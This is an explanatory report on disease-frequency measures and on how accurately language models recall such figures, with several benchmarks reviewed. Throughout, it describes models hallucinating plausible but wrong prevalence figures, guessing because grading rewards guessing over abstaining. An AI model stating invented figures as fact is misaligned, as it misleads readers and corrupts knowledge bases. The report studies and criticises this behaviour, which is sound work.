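# Disease statistics recalled by language models: the risks for AI-written knowledge bases and how to check the figures

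## What a disease statistic says and how a language model comes to state one

A disease statistic is a number that describes how common a disease is, how fast new cases appear, or how much a factor changes a person's risk of it. Epidemiologists produce these numbers by counting cases in surveys, registers and medical records. Doctors use them to judge how likely a diagnosis is, health services use them for planning, and encyclopedia articles on diseases usually include at least one.

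Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state such numbers too. When asked how common schizophrenia is, an LLM will usually give a percentage, even if it can't look anything up, because it draws on what it learned in training. A number produced this way is a *recalled figure*. People have begun to build encyclopedias and databases from recalled material, and in medicine a wrong number can do harm. But nobody can tell whether a recalled figure is right without knowing what it refers to, and a percentage alone leaves most of that out.

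### The measures

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time or over a given period. Incidence is the rate at which new cases arise in a population. Both come in several forms, and other measures compare people who have a risk factor with people who do not. The examples below use an invented town of 10,000 people and a disease that people recover from and can get again.

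| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point prevalence | Share of the population that has the disease at one moment | 200 of 10,000 residents are ill on 1 January: 2% |
| Period prevalence | Share that has it at any time during a stated period | 50 more fall ill during the year, so 250 of 10,000: 2.5% |
| Lifetime prevalence | Share of people now alive who have ever had it | 400 of 10,000 have had it at some time: 4% |
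| Cumulative incidence | Share of people free of the disease at the start who develop it within a stated time | 50 of the 9,800 who were well on 1 January: 0.51% in a year |
| Incidence rate | New cases divided by the total time people spent at risk | 50 cases in about 9,775 person-years: 5.1 per 1,000 person-years |
| Relative risk | Risk in people with a factor divided by risk in people without it | 30 of 1,000 smokers and 10 of 1,000 non-smokers fall ill: 3% ÷ 1% = 3 |
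| Odds ratio | Odds of disease (cases ÷ non-cases) with the factor divided by the odds without it | (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (10 ÷ 990) = 3.06 |
| Population attributable fraction | Share of all cases that would not occur without the factor, if the factor causes the disease | 2,000 smokers have 60 cases and 8,000 non-smokers have 80; without smoking, 100 cases instead of 140: 29% fewer |

A person-year is one person at risk for one year, so a resident who falls ill in July contributes about half of one.

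Confusing two of these measures can produce a large error even when the number itself is accurate. Prevalence counts everyone who is ill now, whenever they fell ill, so it depends on how long a disease lasts as well as how often people get it. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* uses influenza to show how this can mislead, because people recover so quickly that few have it on any given day. HIV infection lasts, so its prevalence is much higher than its incidence. The university's *The Language of Epidemiologists* reports a US prevalence of 467 per 100,000 in 2012 and an incidence of 13.7 new cases per 100,000, a ratio of 34 to 1. The same passage shows how easy it is to lose track of the population behind a figure. It presents the two figures as describing the same population, but they seem to describe different ones. About 1.2 million infections at 467 per 100,000 implies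 some 257 million people, which fits a count of those aged 13 and over. The 43,165 new diagnoses at 13.7 per 100,000 imply 315 million, which fits the whole population.

An odds ratio can also be mistaken for a relative risk. In the table the two are nearly equal only because the disease is rare. If 600 of 1,000 smokers and 200 of 1,000 non-smokers fell ill, the relative risk would still be 3, but the odds ratio would be 6. A model that gives 6 as the relative risk has mislabelled a real odds ratio, which is a different error from inventing a number.

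### Taking apart "about 1% of people have the disease"

The common statement that 1% of people have schizophrenia seems to take a figure for people who will have the disorder at some time and apply it to people who have it now. *A Systematic Review of the Prevalence of Schizophrenia* (Saha, Chant and colleagues, 2005) collected 1,721 estimates from 188 studies in 46 countries and sorted them by what each one measured. The median was 4.6 per 1,000 for point prevalence, 3.3 for period prevalence and 4.0 for lifetime prevalence, all less than half of 1%. The median for lifetime morbid risk was closer to 1%, at 7.2 per 1,000. Lifetime morbid risk is the probability that a person develops the disorder at some point in life, counting years still to come and including people who have already died. Saha and colleagues think "one in a hundred" probably comes from this measure. Its mean, 11.9 per 1,000,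 is closer still to 1%, but a few very high estimates raise it.

The median lifetime prevalence (4.0) is lower than the median point prevalence (4.6), which would be impossible within one population, because everyone who is ill today has been ill at some time. But the medians come from different sets of studies, and the differences between the three types of prevalence were small enough to be due to chance. Of the 132 original studies that covered general populations, 32 cannot help explain the discrepancy because they did not specify which type of prevalence they reported.

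A disease statistic also depends on the case definition, the rule that decides who counts as having the condition. *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues*, a later meta-analysis, found a median lifetime prevalence of 6.35 per 1,000 in studies of schizophrenia alone, 8.8 in studies that also included related disorders, and 17.24 for "probable psychosis". A model could recall any of the three in answer to the same question.

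Place matters at least as much. In *An evaluation of variation in published estimates of schizophrenia prevalence from 1990–2013*, lifetime estimates run from 0.06% in a Tanzanian study to 5% in a South African one, with a median of 0.48%. Estimates can also differ within one country, as with two Canadian studies in that review that gave 0.25% and 1.46%. Subgroups within countries can differ even more. Saha and colleagues found an estimate of 300 per 1,000 among homeless people in Sydney and one of 0.36 per 1,000 among the Amish. This is why the textbook *Epidemiologic Methods* says that any prevalence should specify its calendar period, age range and place. Psychiatric Times' *Lies, Damn Lies, and Statistics* criticized the US National Institute of Mental Health for using a worldwide median to justify a US figure of 0.3% a year.

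A study's method can also affect the figure. RTI International, a US research institute, estimated that 1.8% of American adults aged 18 to 65 have had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder at some time, two to three times what earlier studies had found. According to the Treatment Advocacy Center's *More people with schizophrenia in the U.S. than previously reported*, clinicians interviewed people in prisons, state psychiatric hospitals and homeless shelters, whom earlier estimates had left out. This may explain part of the difference.

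Finally, a complete figure needs a measure of its uncertainty. *Most People With Schizophrenia Aren't Getting Treated* (2024) reports that the American survey questioned almost 4,800 people between 2020 and 2022 and found 114 with a diagnosis. With 114 cases, chance alone puts a margin of roughly 18% on either side of the 1.8% estimate, so the true value could easily be 1.5% or 2.1%. That margin does not account for how the survey drew and weighted its sample. *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) sets out an 18-item checklist for authors who combine several sources into one estimate, and it requires a quantitative measure of uncertainty. Older studies rarely meet that standard, and none of the general-population studies that Saha and colleagues analysed gave confidence limits with its prevalence.

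In full, the American estimate is that 1.8% of US adults aged 18 to 65 (perhaps 1.5% to 2.1%) had ever had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or schizophreniform disorder. It is based on clinical interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with almost 4,800 people, some of them in prisons, hospitals and shelters. Writers understandably shorten such statements, but a reader who sees only "about 1%" can't tell which estimate to compare it with. That figure is roughly double the worldwide median for lifetime prevalence and about half the American estimate for the wider group of disorders.

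### Recall, retrieval and references added afterwards

A model can produce a number by *recall*, from its training alone, or by *retrieval*, from documents it is given or searches for before it answers. It can also recall a number first and then compose a citation for it, or a separate program can search afterwards for a source that matches the number.

To a reader, a recalled figure with an added reference looks the same as a retrieved one, because both have a footnote. But a retrieved figure is taken from its source, so it would have been different if the source had contained a different number. A recalled figure would have stayed the same, and its footnote would cite a document that contradicts it. A retrieved figure can still be wrong, since the document may contain an error or report incidence when the question was about prevalence, but a checker can trace the number back to its origin.

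An *LLM-written knowledge base* is an encyclopedia, wiki, table or database whose contents a large language model wrote. The model can retrieve the figures from sources or recall them, and recalled figures are harder to notice in a knowledge base than in a chat. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who repeats a question in a chat may see the answers vary like this, but a knowledge base page stores only one of them.

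Mistakes in a knowledge base also spread differently from mistakes in chat answers. If a model's answers vary, ten thousand people who each ask a chatbot will get a mixture of right and wrong numbers. Everyone who reads a wrong page gets the same wrong number, and some of them copy it into other documents, perhaps including text used to train later models. Correcting the page fixes the number for every later reader, which correcting a chat answer does not do, but somebody has to check the number first.

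### Why a model states a number it does not know

An LLM begins as a *base model*, which is produced by pretraining. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts it to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Sentences that open with "The prevalence of the disease is about" nearly always continue with a number, and hardly ever with an admission that the writer doesn't know. A model can therefore learn that the answer should be a fairly small and probably round percentage without learning the correct figure.

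Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a theorem. "Hallucinate" here means to generate a plausible falsehood. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In their sense, a language model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

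The proof uses an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. Then the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the statements in a training corpus give a fact that appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further statements would give facts that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. The share of facts seen once is used to estimate how often the model errs, but the errors are about facts it never saw.

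The original theorem concerned text generated without any question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend it to questions and allow the model to abstain. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *δ* measures miscalibration. Take 100 million training statements of disease figures, 20% of them one-offs, and 999 possible wrong values for each figure. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.002 − 0.015 − *δ*. A well-calibrated base model must get at least 18% of such questions wrong, and the usual shorthand rounds this to "20% seen once, 20% wrong".

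The 20% in that sum is a share of statements, and the share of distinct figures that appeared only once can be much higher. If the other 80 million statements repeat 5 million figures sixteen times each, then 20 million of the 25 million distinct figures, or 80%, appeared only once. The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With 100,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.33 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing, but this does not mean the model is more accurate.

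A calibrated base model cannot avoid errors by abstaining, because it abstains only about as often as its training text does. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but if 5% of the training answers were abstentions, its *δ* would be 0.95 and the bound would again be vacuous.

Disease figures strain most of the other assumptions:

- The theorem treats facts as arbitrary, with each answer random and unrelated to the rest. Prevalences have patterns. Neighbouring countries often resemble each other, and a model can exploit that to land close to a figure it never saw, which should lower the error rate.
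- It assumes one correct answer per question, written in one way. Schizophrenia has at least half a dozen defensible ones.
- It assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. A knowledge base with a page for every disease asks about obscure ones far more often than ordinary writing does, so its error rate should be higher.
- It assumes error-free training data. The fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual put the lifetime prevalence of schizophrenia at between 0.5% and 1%, and textbooks often repeat this; Bhugra (2005), in *The Global Prevalence of Schizophrenia*, wrote that the true figure is 4.0 per 1,000. A number repeated that widely is no one-off. A model can recall it perfectly and still be wrong.

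The 2023 version is more fragile in that its bound becomes uninformative once the corpus exceeds a limit set by the number of unseen statements, unless probability is spread fairly evenly over the unseen facts (*Innovation*, 2026).

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained n-gram models, which predict the next word from only the last few, on data in which they controlled the share of facts seen once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The direction matches the prediction, but the slope is about half what the shorthand suggests. The theorem allows this because miscalibration also rose. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases but worsened calibration. The 20% rule is therefore a better guide to which figures are at risk than to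 the error rate.

None of this has to hold for a finished chatbot. After pretraining, developers reshape the model's behaviour in post-training, which tends to worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the idea that hallucination is inevitable: a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates. They argue that chatbots still hallucinate because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 40% chance of being right about a prevalence scores 0.4 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, and guessing scores better on average whenever that chance is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Search does not remove the incentive, since a guess can still earn a point when the search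 returns no clear answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the other model scores −4. As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

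The 2026 paper tested a simple way to reduce guessing in four models then at the frontier. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, as did that of the other three models. A developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

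It is harder to say how much of the guessing this incentive explains. The experiments show that common tests reward guessing, but not that the tests caused it, and gpt-5-thinking-mini learned to abstain on half the questions while those same tests were in use. Still, the argument applies fairly well to disease figures. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask for something, and this is also true of requests for encyclopedia articles. If the article's template has a field for prevalence, a percentage fills it, while an abstention makes the article look unfinished.

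## Two tests that asked chatbots for disease figures

The simplest way to find out how often recalled figures are right is to ask a chatbot for some and look up the answers. Eight researchers at the drug company Sanofi did this in late 2023. People who study a drug's safety need to know how common a disease is among those who don't take the drug, and the researchers wanted to see whether a chatbot could supply that number. In 2024 another group put more than 24,000 medical questions, most of them about numbers, to two leading models. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores are out of date. But anyone designing a later test still has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct and how to score "I don't know".

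### Twenty-one questions, asked twice

For *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 21 questions about the prevalence and incidence of four diseases in the United States. Eleven questions were about two common diseases, hypertension and diabetes, and ten were about two rare ones, laryngeal cancer and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement). Some questions specified an age group, a sex or a year. One researcher searched government statistics, treatment guidelines and journals for each *reference value*, the published figure used to check an answer, and a colleague verified it.

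The researcher then asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard each question in a new chat, and repeated this on another date, for a total of 42 answers per chatbot. An answer counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the reference value. The largest difference that still counts as correct is called the *tolerance*.

| | ChatGPT-4 | Google Bard | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 32 | 21 | 19 |
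| Wrong answers | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Unanswered | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Accuracy (share of all 42) | 76.2% | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| Accuracy on common diseases | 81.8% | 63.6% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy on rare diseases | 70.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Consistency between the two dates | 71.4% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

ChatGPT-3.5 has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it also gave the fewest wrong figures. Like most tests, this one scores an unanswered question the same as a wrong figure. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives ChatGPT-4 a score of 23, ChatGPT-3.5 a score of 12 and Bard a score of 6. Someone who would rather leave a field blank than print a wrong prevalence should have preferred ChatGPT-3.5 to Bard.

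Bard got only half of its figures right even though, according to Zhu and colleagues, it could draw on the internet while it answered and ChatGPT could not. Bard's figures were therefore not purely recalled.

All three chatbots did worse on rare diseases. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 16 of 22 questions correctly on common diseases but only 3 of 20 on rare ones. ChatGPT-4's gap (18 of 22 against 14 of 20) was small enough to be chance. A gap would be expected if models recall best what their training text repeats most. But ALS and laryngeal cancer are favourable examples of rare diseases, because the researchers chose ones for which they could find reliable US statistics. Models have less to learn from where good statistics are scarce, so ChatGPT-4 would probably have scored below 70% on a typical rare disease.

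The two answers to a question counted as consistent if they were within 10% of each other. ChatGPT-4 was consistent on 15 of 21 questions. The scores for the other chatbots exclude questions they answered on neither date, leaving Bard consistent on 11 of 19 and ChatGPT-3.5 on 7 of 15. The counts imply that in four of its eight inconsistent pairs, ChatGPT-3.5 gave a figure on one date and no answer on the other, which is a less serious fault than giving two conflicting figures.

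Consistency is also a poor measure of accuracy. A model that has learned a wrong number well will repeat it every time. If the reference value is 100, answers of 91 and 109 both count as accurate but are inconsistent with each other.

### How much 32 out of 42 can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit a result reasonably well. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

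(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share of right answers, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 32/42 and *n* = 42, the interval runs from 61% to 87%.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes the 42 answers are independent. If ChatGPT-4 had learned a wrong figure for laryngeal cancer, it would probably have given that figure on both dates. If the two answers to each question were always both right or both wrong, the second round would add no information, the sample would effectively be 21 questions, and the interval would widen to between 55% and 89%. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between the two answers to a question, 42 answers are equivalent to about 42/(1 + ρ) independent ones. A ρ of 0.5 makes them equivalent to 28 and gives an interval of 58% to 88%.

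The same problem affects the comparison between chatbots. Zhu and colleagues used a standard test that assumes independent answers, and report a p-value of 0.030 for ChatGPT-4's lead over Bard. With 21 answers per chatbot, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.08. Comparing the chatbots question by question might recover some of the lost precision, since all three got the same questions.

The questions also overlap in subject, so a model that has learned one government report on diabetes may answer several of them from it. They cover only four diseases, so no interval computed from the answers can show how ChatGPT-4 would have done on a fifth.

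### What a 10% tolerance means for common and rare diseases

The tolerance has to mean a tenth of the reference value, because a tolerance of ten percentage points would let any answer between zero and 10% pass for a rare disease.

For a common condition with a prevalence of 45%, any answer from 40.5% to 49.5% passes. In a country with 250 million adults, the highest and lowest passing answers differ by more than 22 million people. For a rare disease with a prevalence of 5 per 100,000, any answer from 4.5 to 5.5 per 100,000 passes, and the difference is 2,500 people in the same population.

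Measuring prevalence to within 10% of its true value is much harder for a rare disease than for a common one. For a prevalence of 45%, a random sample of about 470 people is enough to get an estimate that precise with 95% confidence. For a prevalence of 5 per 100,000, it takes about 384 cases, which requires a population of about 7.7 million. So two careful studies of ALS in different states could easily disagree by more than 10% through chance alone. A model that correctly recalled one study's figure would then fail the test if the checker had chosen the other.

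Rounding makes this worse. A model that rounds 47.3% to 47% is off by less than 1%, but one that rounds 2.6 per 100,000 to 3 is off by 15% and fails. Some of the gap between common and rare diseases may therefore come from the tolerance rather than from what the chatbots had learned. A fairer rule would accept any answer within the reference value's confidence interval or within 10% of the value, whichever range is wider.

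### EBMQA: choosing a range instead of stating a number

A test with four diseases shows little about medicine in general. Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2024) automatically generated 105,222 questions for *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge*. They called the collection EBMQA (evidence-based medicine questions and answers).

The questions came from a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as points joined by labelled links. The Israeli company Kahun, which employed most of the authors, had built the graph for its diagnostic tool. Its medical experts had mapped more than 20 million relations from over 50,000 journal articles. In a typical entry, one point holds a disorder and a population, and another holds a symptom. The link between them holds a number, such as 60% if that share of patients with the disorder have the symptom. A program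 inserted the names into a template for that type of link to produce a question with a known answer.

*Semantic* questions, such as which sex is more likely to develop osteoarthritis, have answers in words. *Numeric* questions are about how large something is. The model usually answers them by choosing a low, middle or high range, or "I do not know", instead of stating a number.

The graph stores a low estimate, a high estimate and their midpoint for each relation. For each type of question, Avnat and colleagues calculated the median of all the midpoints and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a midpoint from that median. The middle range runs from one MAD below the median to one MAD above it. The correct answer is the range that contains the relation's midpoint.

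With this method, a program can generate plausible wrong answers for every question, so no one has to write them. It also avoids having to decide how close a free-form answer must be to count as correct. Measures that can exceed 1, such as relative risk, have four ranges, two for factors that lower the risk and two for factors that raise it.

The ranges are very wide, though. One question asks how common dysuria (painful urination) is in female patients and offers less than 5%, 5% to 54%, and more than 54%. If the true figure were 53%, an estimate of 6% would get full marks, although by the standard of the Sanofi test it would be wrong by a factor of nearly nine. An estimate of 55% would get no marks despite being much closer.

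About 70% of the questions ask for what Avnat and colleagues call sensitivity, which is not a disease statistic in the usual sense. It is roughly how often people with a disorder have a particular symptom or finding. Prevalence and relative risk each account for fewer than 900 questions.

Avnat and colleagues gave 24,542 of the questions to GPT-4 and to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model. They computed each model's accuracy only over the questions it answered.

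| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic questions: accuracy | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| Semantic questions: share answered | 91.3% | 98.3% |
| Numeric questions: accuracy | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Numeric questions: share answered | 63.7% | 96.4% |
| Numeric questions right, out of 22,000 | 8,583 | 12,038 |
| Numeric questions wrong | 5,422 | 9,177 |
| Numeric questions declined | 7,995 | 785 |

The paper's abstract gives Claude's accuracy on numeric questions as 63.7%, but that is the share of those questions it answered. Its accuracy based on the counts in the results is 61.3%. The results also give the share of semantic questions that Claude answered as 94.6%, but the counts beside that figure (2,320 of 2,542) work out to 91.3%.

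Both models did worse on numerical questions than on semantic ones, which Avnat and colleagues present as their main finding. But the two kinds of question also differ in format. Semantic questions can have several correct answers and give partial credit, and some offer only two choices. A seven-point difference could come from the format as easily as from the subject.

Guessing is a firmer point of comparison. Picking one of three ranges at random would be right 33% of the time, and always picking the middle range would be right about 47% of the time. GPT-4 scored 57%, less than ten percentage points above always picking the middle range, which requires no medical knowledge. On incidence questions, the large group closest to this report's subject, Claude scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 54%.

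Two physicians and four medical students also answered 100 of the numeric questions. They averaged 82% on those they chose to answer, and 78% when they had to guess the rest. Claude averaged 64% on the same questions, and GPT-4 56%. Six people is a small sample, but their scores varied little and were well above those of both models.

Claude's lead over GPT-4 depends on how often each range was the correct answer. Claude was right 81% of the time when the answer was the middle range, but only 47% when it was low and 37% when it was high. GPT-4 did better on low and high answers (64% each) than on middle ones (48%). Claude seems to have favoured the middle range, which was the most common correct answer. If each range counts equally, GPT-4 is ahead by 59% to 55%.

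### What the models gained by abstaining

Claude declined more than a third of the numeric questions, and GPT-4 declined fewer than 4%. Whether that caution was worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Of all 22,000 questions, GPT-4 got 55% right and 42% wrong, while Claude got 39% right and 25% wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Claude's net score is 14 per hundred questions and GPT-4's is 13, practically a tie. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, Claude scores −35 and GPT-4 scores −70, both worse than the zero they would have scored by declining every question.

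GPT-4 answered 7,210 more questions than Claude and got 3,455 more right, which is 48% of the difference. Always choosing the middle range would have been right almost exactly as often. The extra answers made GPT-4 look more useful, but they gave readers little more information than that fixed guess would.

Abstention helps most when a model declines the questions it would have got wrong. Evidence that Claude did this is mixed. Its accuracy was 60% on widespread disorders and 64% on rare ones, while GPT-4's fell from 59% to 53%. Claude also seems to have declined more of the questions on rare disorders. It answered 68% as many questions as GPT-4 on widespread disorders but only 57% as many on rare ones. However, Avnat and colleagues found no significant relation across medical specialties between how often a model answered and how often it was right. In a trial on 100 questions, Claude's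 accuracy fell from 64% to 59% without the "I do not know" option, a difference that could be due to chance.

So when Claude abstained, that was some evidence that it did not know the figure, but nearly four in ten of the numeric answers it did give were wrong.

### Reading and arithmetic are different skills

Zhu and colleagues also gave ChatGPT-4 the reference documents before asking the questions, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 89.5%. No score out of 21 questions or 42 answers comes to 89.5%, but 17 out of 19 and 34 out of 38 both do, so the follow-up apparently left some questions out. With samples this small, the rise could be due to chance. The follow-up also tested only whether ChatGPT-4 could find the answers in documents the researchers had already chosen for it.

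Larger tests confirm that models do much better when they are given the text. *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about research articles on neglected tropical diseases. In one part, the article states the answer outright. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking, a Chinese open model, got 93% of these questions exactly right with the article and 2% without it. Across fourteen models, the average fell from 78% to 12%.

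The 93% measures how well the model reads an article it is given, so it is not evidence that the model knows epidemiology. The 2% probably doesn't measure recall either. Picking a single option at random would score about 31%, so a model that scores 2% must be doing something other than guessing. The instructions say that a question may have no correct option, so a model without the article can select nothing. When Wei and colleagues gave four models the wrong article, between 82% and 100% of the answers on two parts of the test were empty.

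Models also do worse when the article does not state the answer. On questions that required combining several findings, the best model scored 87%, and most scored well below that.

A model can also get arithmetic wrong when it has been given all the numbers. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on lists of patients' temperatures, heart rates and other measurements. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, found individual values 100% of the time and got 97% of calculations right, but it was right only 79% of the time when it had to count how many readings met some condition. Its counting score fell to 62% when the same measurements appeared in the varied wording of real clinical notes.

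Prevalence figures come from such counts, so a model that works one out from raw records can go wrong without recalling anything. A model trained specially for medicine isn't necessarily safer. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's small Gemma 3 model, got 16% of the counting questions right, compared with 42% for the ordinary version. A builder can avoid most counting errors by having the model write a program to do the counting, but this won't correct a figure that the model recalled wrongly.

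### How well newer models recall facts

*From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen current models on 3,076 questions from four collections. The best models exceeded the human expert baseline on questions from the US medical licensing exam and on questions about research abstracts. The smaller models from six developers trailed the same developers' larger models by 8.7 percentage points, and only two of the six reached the expert level on the licensing questions.

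Those exams offer a list of answers, which somebody writing an encyclopedia article doesn't have. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK Health Security Agency, measured how much the list helps. Its test, PubHealthBench, contains 8,090 questions about British public health guidance, each with seven possible answers. The models could not search. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model in early 2025, scored 93% on the subset that experts had reviewed. People without specialist training scored 88%, with a search engine and about two minutes per question.

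Harris and colleagues then removed the answer options and used a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether evidence supports a claim, to compare each free-text answer with the official guidance. GPT-4.5's score fell to 59%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 74%. The score of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, fell from 87% to 39%.

Some of the fall occurred because the judge marked free answers down for adding advice that the guidance does not contain, which is not a failure of recall. More often, the answers left out or contradicted the guidance. If models also do worse when they answer questions about numbers freely, EBMQA's scores of 61% and 57% overstate how often those models could have stated a correct figure. PubHealthBench also counts refusals as errors, so GPT-4o, from OpenAI, has an official multiple-choice score of 81%, although it was right on 92% of the questions it answered.

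Small open models appeal to anyone who needs millions of entries cheaply, but they remain weak. *LABEL*, a November 2026 test of drug knowledge, asked four of them what drugs are for and when patients should not take them. *LABEL* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite-3.1-8B correctly answered 59% of the questions about what drugs are for and 13% of those about when not to take them. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 56% and 33%. Granite declined to answer at least half of the questions about when not to take a drug, while OLMo rarely declined and got most of them wrong. OLMo scored 20 points higher on these questions, but it would do more damage to a knowledge base because it would add wrong entries where Granite would often leave gaps.

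The wording of a prompt can change how often a model declines to answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) scores models on both answering the questions they can and declining the ones they should. With a more compact prompt, Meta's Llama-3-8B declined 73% of the questions it should have declined and its combined score rose by 9 points, but its accuracy on the questions it should have answered fell from 41% to 37%. Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, scored only 0.25 in medicine, compared with 0.68 in science.

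The most recent results on recall come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions in six fields, including health. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. Models answer without searching and are told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

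The grading is much stricter than in the Sanofi test. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coal to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is off by less than 1% but counts as only "partially correct".

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The *hallucination rate* is the share of a model's misses that were wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or abstentions:

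hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + abstained)

In the table below, the accuracy and one other number for each model come from the published figures. The rest are calculated from these and are approximate.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original, 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
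| Claude Fable 5.1 | original, 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | revised, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

In November 2025, the best accuracy of any model was 39%, and only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Artificial Analysis later recorded 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the original questions. The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy, so the improvement since 2025 is even larger than it looks in the table. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the improvement, since models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones.

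Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus did, mainly because it answers more questions correctly. When it does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. This share is called the hallucination rate, and other developers have achieved much lower ones, such as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But a model that declines to answer nearly every question also gets a low rate, and the lowest on the original questions was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

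These scores cover hard facts in general, and Artificial Analysis shows health results only relative to other models. The Sanofi questions look easier, though, because they concern well-documented diseases and allow a 10% tolerance, so Fable 5.2 would very likely beat ChatGPT-4's 76%. Its performance on obscure diseases, or on those for which published studies disagree, is harder to predict. Fable 5.2 also gave its 12% of wrong answers after being warned to abstain when unsure, and the share may well be higher when a request for an encyclopedia article includes no such warning.

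## A test of whether models know how risk varies between groups of people

Patients and doctors usually want a figure for people of a certain age, sex or weight, and medical references often give one. A model can give a disease's overall prevalence correctly and still get these breakdowns wrong. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 169 tasks to test how well models recall such breakdowns. It compares their answers with ten US datasets, four of which are health surveys. NHANES combines interviews with physical examinations, BRFSS asks people by telephone about illnesses and habits, MEPS covers the use and cost of health care, and NSDUH covers drug use and mental health. The other six datasets cover subjects such as jobs, household wealth, political views and arrests.

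Seventy-five of the tasks use one factor, as in diabetes by state. The other 94 combine two to five, as in diabetes by age, education, sex, race and income.

### Why a breakdown is harder to recall than an average

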